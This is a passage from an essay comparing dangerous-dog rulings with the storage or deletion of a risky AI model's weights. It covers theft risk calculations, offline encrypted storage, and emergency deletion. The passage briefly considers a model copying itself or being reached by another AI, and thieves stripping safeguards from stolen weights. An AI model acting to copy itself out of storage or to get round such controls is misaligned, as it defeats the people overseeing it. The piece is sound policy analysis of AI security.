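A court cannot undo a dog's death if it was a mistake. Storing a model's weights avoids this problem because the model can be restored. Officials who were worried about a model could have it withdrawn and its weights secured the same day, and a court could then take months to decide whether they were right. A dog in the same position has to wait in kennels, which is hard on the dog and costs the public money.

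A stored model is also useful as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues could not have investigated the July incident as they did if Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5. Their results should help developers recognise the same fault in other models, including future ones.

But storage is reversible only while the weights are secure. The police can catch an escaped dog and return it to its pen, as they did with Lightning, but nobody can be sure of recovering stolen weights, because the thief can copy the file in minutes. Theft is therefore as irreversible as deletion, and a holder who waits too long may lose the chance to choose between storage and deletion.

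A stolen model could also do harm on a larger scale than an escaped dog, which can hurt the people nearby until someone stops it. A thief with the model's weights can run many copies at once. Google warns that whoever has the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards, so a stolen model could be more dangerous than it was when the public could use it.

### The risk of theft

The risk formula used for Lightning does not suit stored weights. It treats each lapse as temporary, but a theft lasts for good. A better question is how likely it is that somebody steals the weights at least once:

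Chance of theft over n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of theft in a single year, assumed to stay the same. The yearly chances below are invented.

| Chance of theft in one year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1% | about 5% |
| 1% | about 10% | about 39% |

A small yearly risk adds up if the holder keeps the weights indefinitely, as Anthropic has promised to do. By contrast, the risk of keeping Bruce in the sanctuary would have ended when he died, after perhaps eight years.

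Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 0.1%, the holder keeps the weights for fifty years, and a theft has a one in ten chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The chance of a theft over the fifty years is about 0.049, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.049 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 49. The similar calculation for Bruce's sanctuary gave 0.12 serious bites. A failure rate that might be acceptable for a dog could be far too high for a model.

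These figures probably overstate the danger in later years. As other developers catch up, a thief gains less from an old model because equally capable ones become freely available. Even in June, much weaker models could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. If nobody steals the weights while the model is ahead of the others, most of the danger may have passed.

How fast the danger fades depends on what the model can do. Google recommends a moderate level of security for models that could help with cyberattacks, partly because automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage after a theft. It is more worried about models that could help with biological and similar weapons, since some of these are hard to defend against. Mythos 5 may therefore become safer to keep as programmers fix the software flaws it can find, but a model that helps someone design a pathogen could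 stay dangerous for decades.

This matters for a compromise that a reader suggested in reply to Haggstrom, in which researchers would study the model in a secure offline facility and then delete it on a fixed date. For a model that is dangerous mainly for hacking, most of the risk might be gone by then. The plan makes more sense for a biological model, because researchers would learn most in the first few years and the danger would continue. In either case, a review on that date would be better than automatic deletion, since the holder would by then know more about the model and the thieves.

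### What secure storage requires

Secure storage has to keep out governments and insiders as well as ordinary criminals. The security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was meant to stop most hackers, criminal groups and corporate spies. It required roughly 5–10% of the company's employees to work on security. It was not meant to stop a government that targeted Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or the most sophisticated insiders. These attackers are also the most likely to want a dangerous model and to have the computers to run it.

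Anthropic and Google now recommend that the industry aim for much stronger security for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own, but it has begun researching unusual defenses against the best-resourced attackers. Google accepts that such security would slow its own researchers, but thinks it would be justified.

A stored model is easier to protect than one in use. A company that sells access to a model has to keep the weights on computers connected to the internet, and many of its employees need to work with them. The company could keep a retired model on one or two encrypted drives with no network connection, and require several people to agree before anyone opened them. The model could not copy itself because it would not be running, and another AI could not reach it without human help. Stronger security would hardly slow anyone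 down, because nobody would be using the model daily.

The holder still has to follow these rules for as long as it keeps the weights. Employees leave, owners change, and a company that no longer earns anything from a model may lose interest in guarding it. An outside inspector could check the storage site every year, as Multnomah County does with dangerous dog facilities. This would be easier than checking whether a dog wears its muzzle, because the drives should always be in the same place.

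### When deletion would still be necessary

Anthropic's old policy contains the strongest case for deletion. If theft of a model's weights could cause a catastrophe and the holder cannot protect them, the holder should delete them unless somebody else can keep them safe. A change of keeper saved Yosser, and a company with poor security might likewise hand its model to a government laboratory or a better-protected competitor. But the transfer creates a risk, and a competitor might be tempted to use the model itself.

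Deletion may also be necessary in an emergency. If attackers are inside the network and about to reach the weights, the holder may have only minutes to act. No court could rule that quickly, and Merseyside Police waited months for a decision about Eddie. The holder would therefore need to decide in advance what counts as an emergency, who may order the deletion and which copies to destroy. The holder might only need to destroy the copies on the network, and could keep one offline if the attackers could not reach it.

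A holder that repeatedly breaks its storage conditions is much like Parsonage, who did not keep his promises about Rocco. If nobody suitable will take over the weights, deleting them is safer than accepting another promise from the holder. The same applies when a company closes, because its creditors may want to sell the weights and the highest bidder may be entirely unsuitable to hold them.

Sometimes a model must be deleted whether or not it is dangerous, because keeping it is itself the wrong that deletion is meant to end. Storage would not have satisfied the FTC in Everalbum's case, since the company would still have held something valuable that it had made from customers' photos without their proper consent.

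The holder of a model that could help cause mass deaths might reasonably delete it even if their security were good, because no storage is perfectly secure and there may be little left to learn from the model after researchers have studied it. But the holder should first check that deletion would reduce the danger. If thieves already have the weights, deleting the original would not stop them, and it would make it harder for defenders to find out what the stolen model can do.
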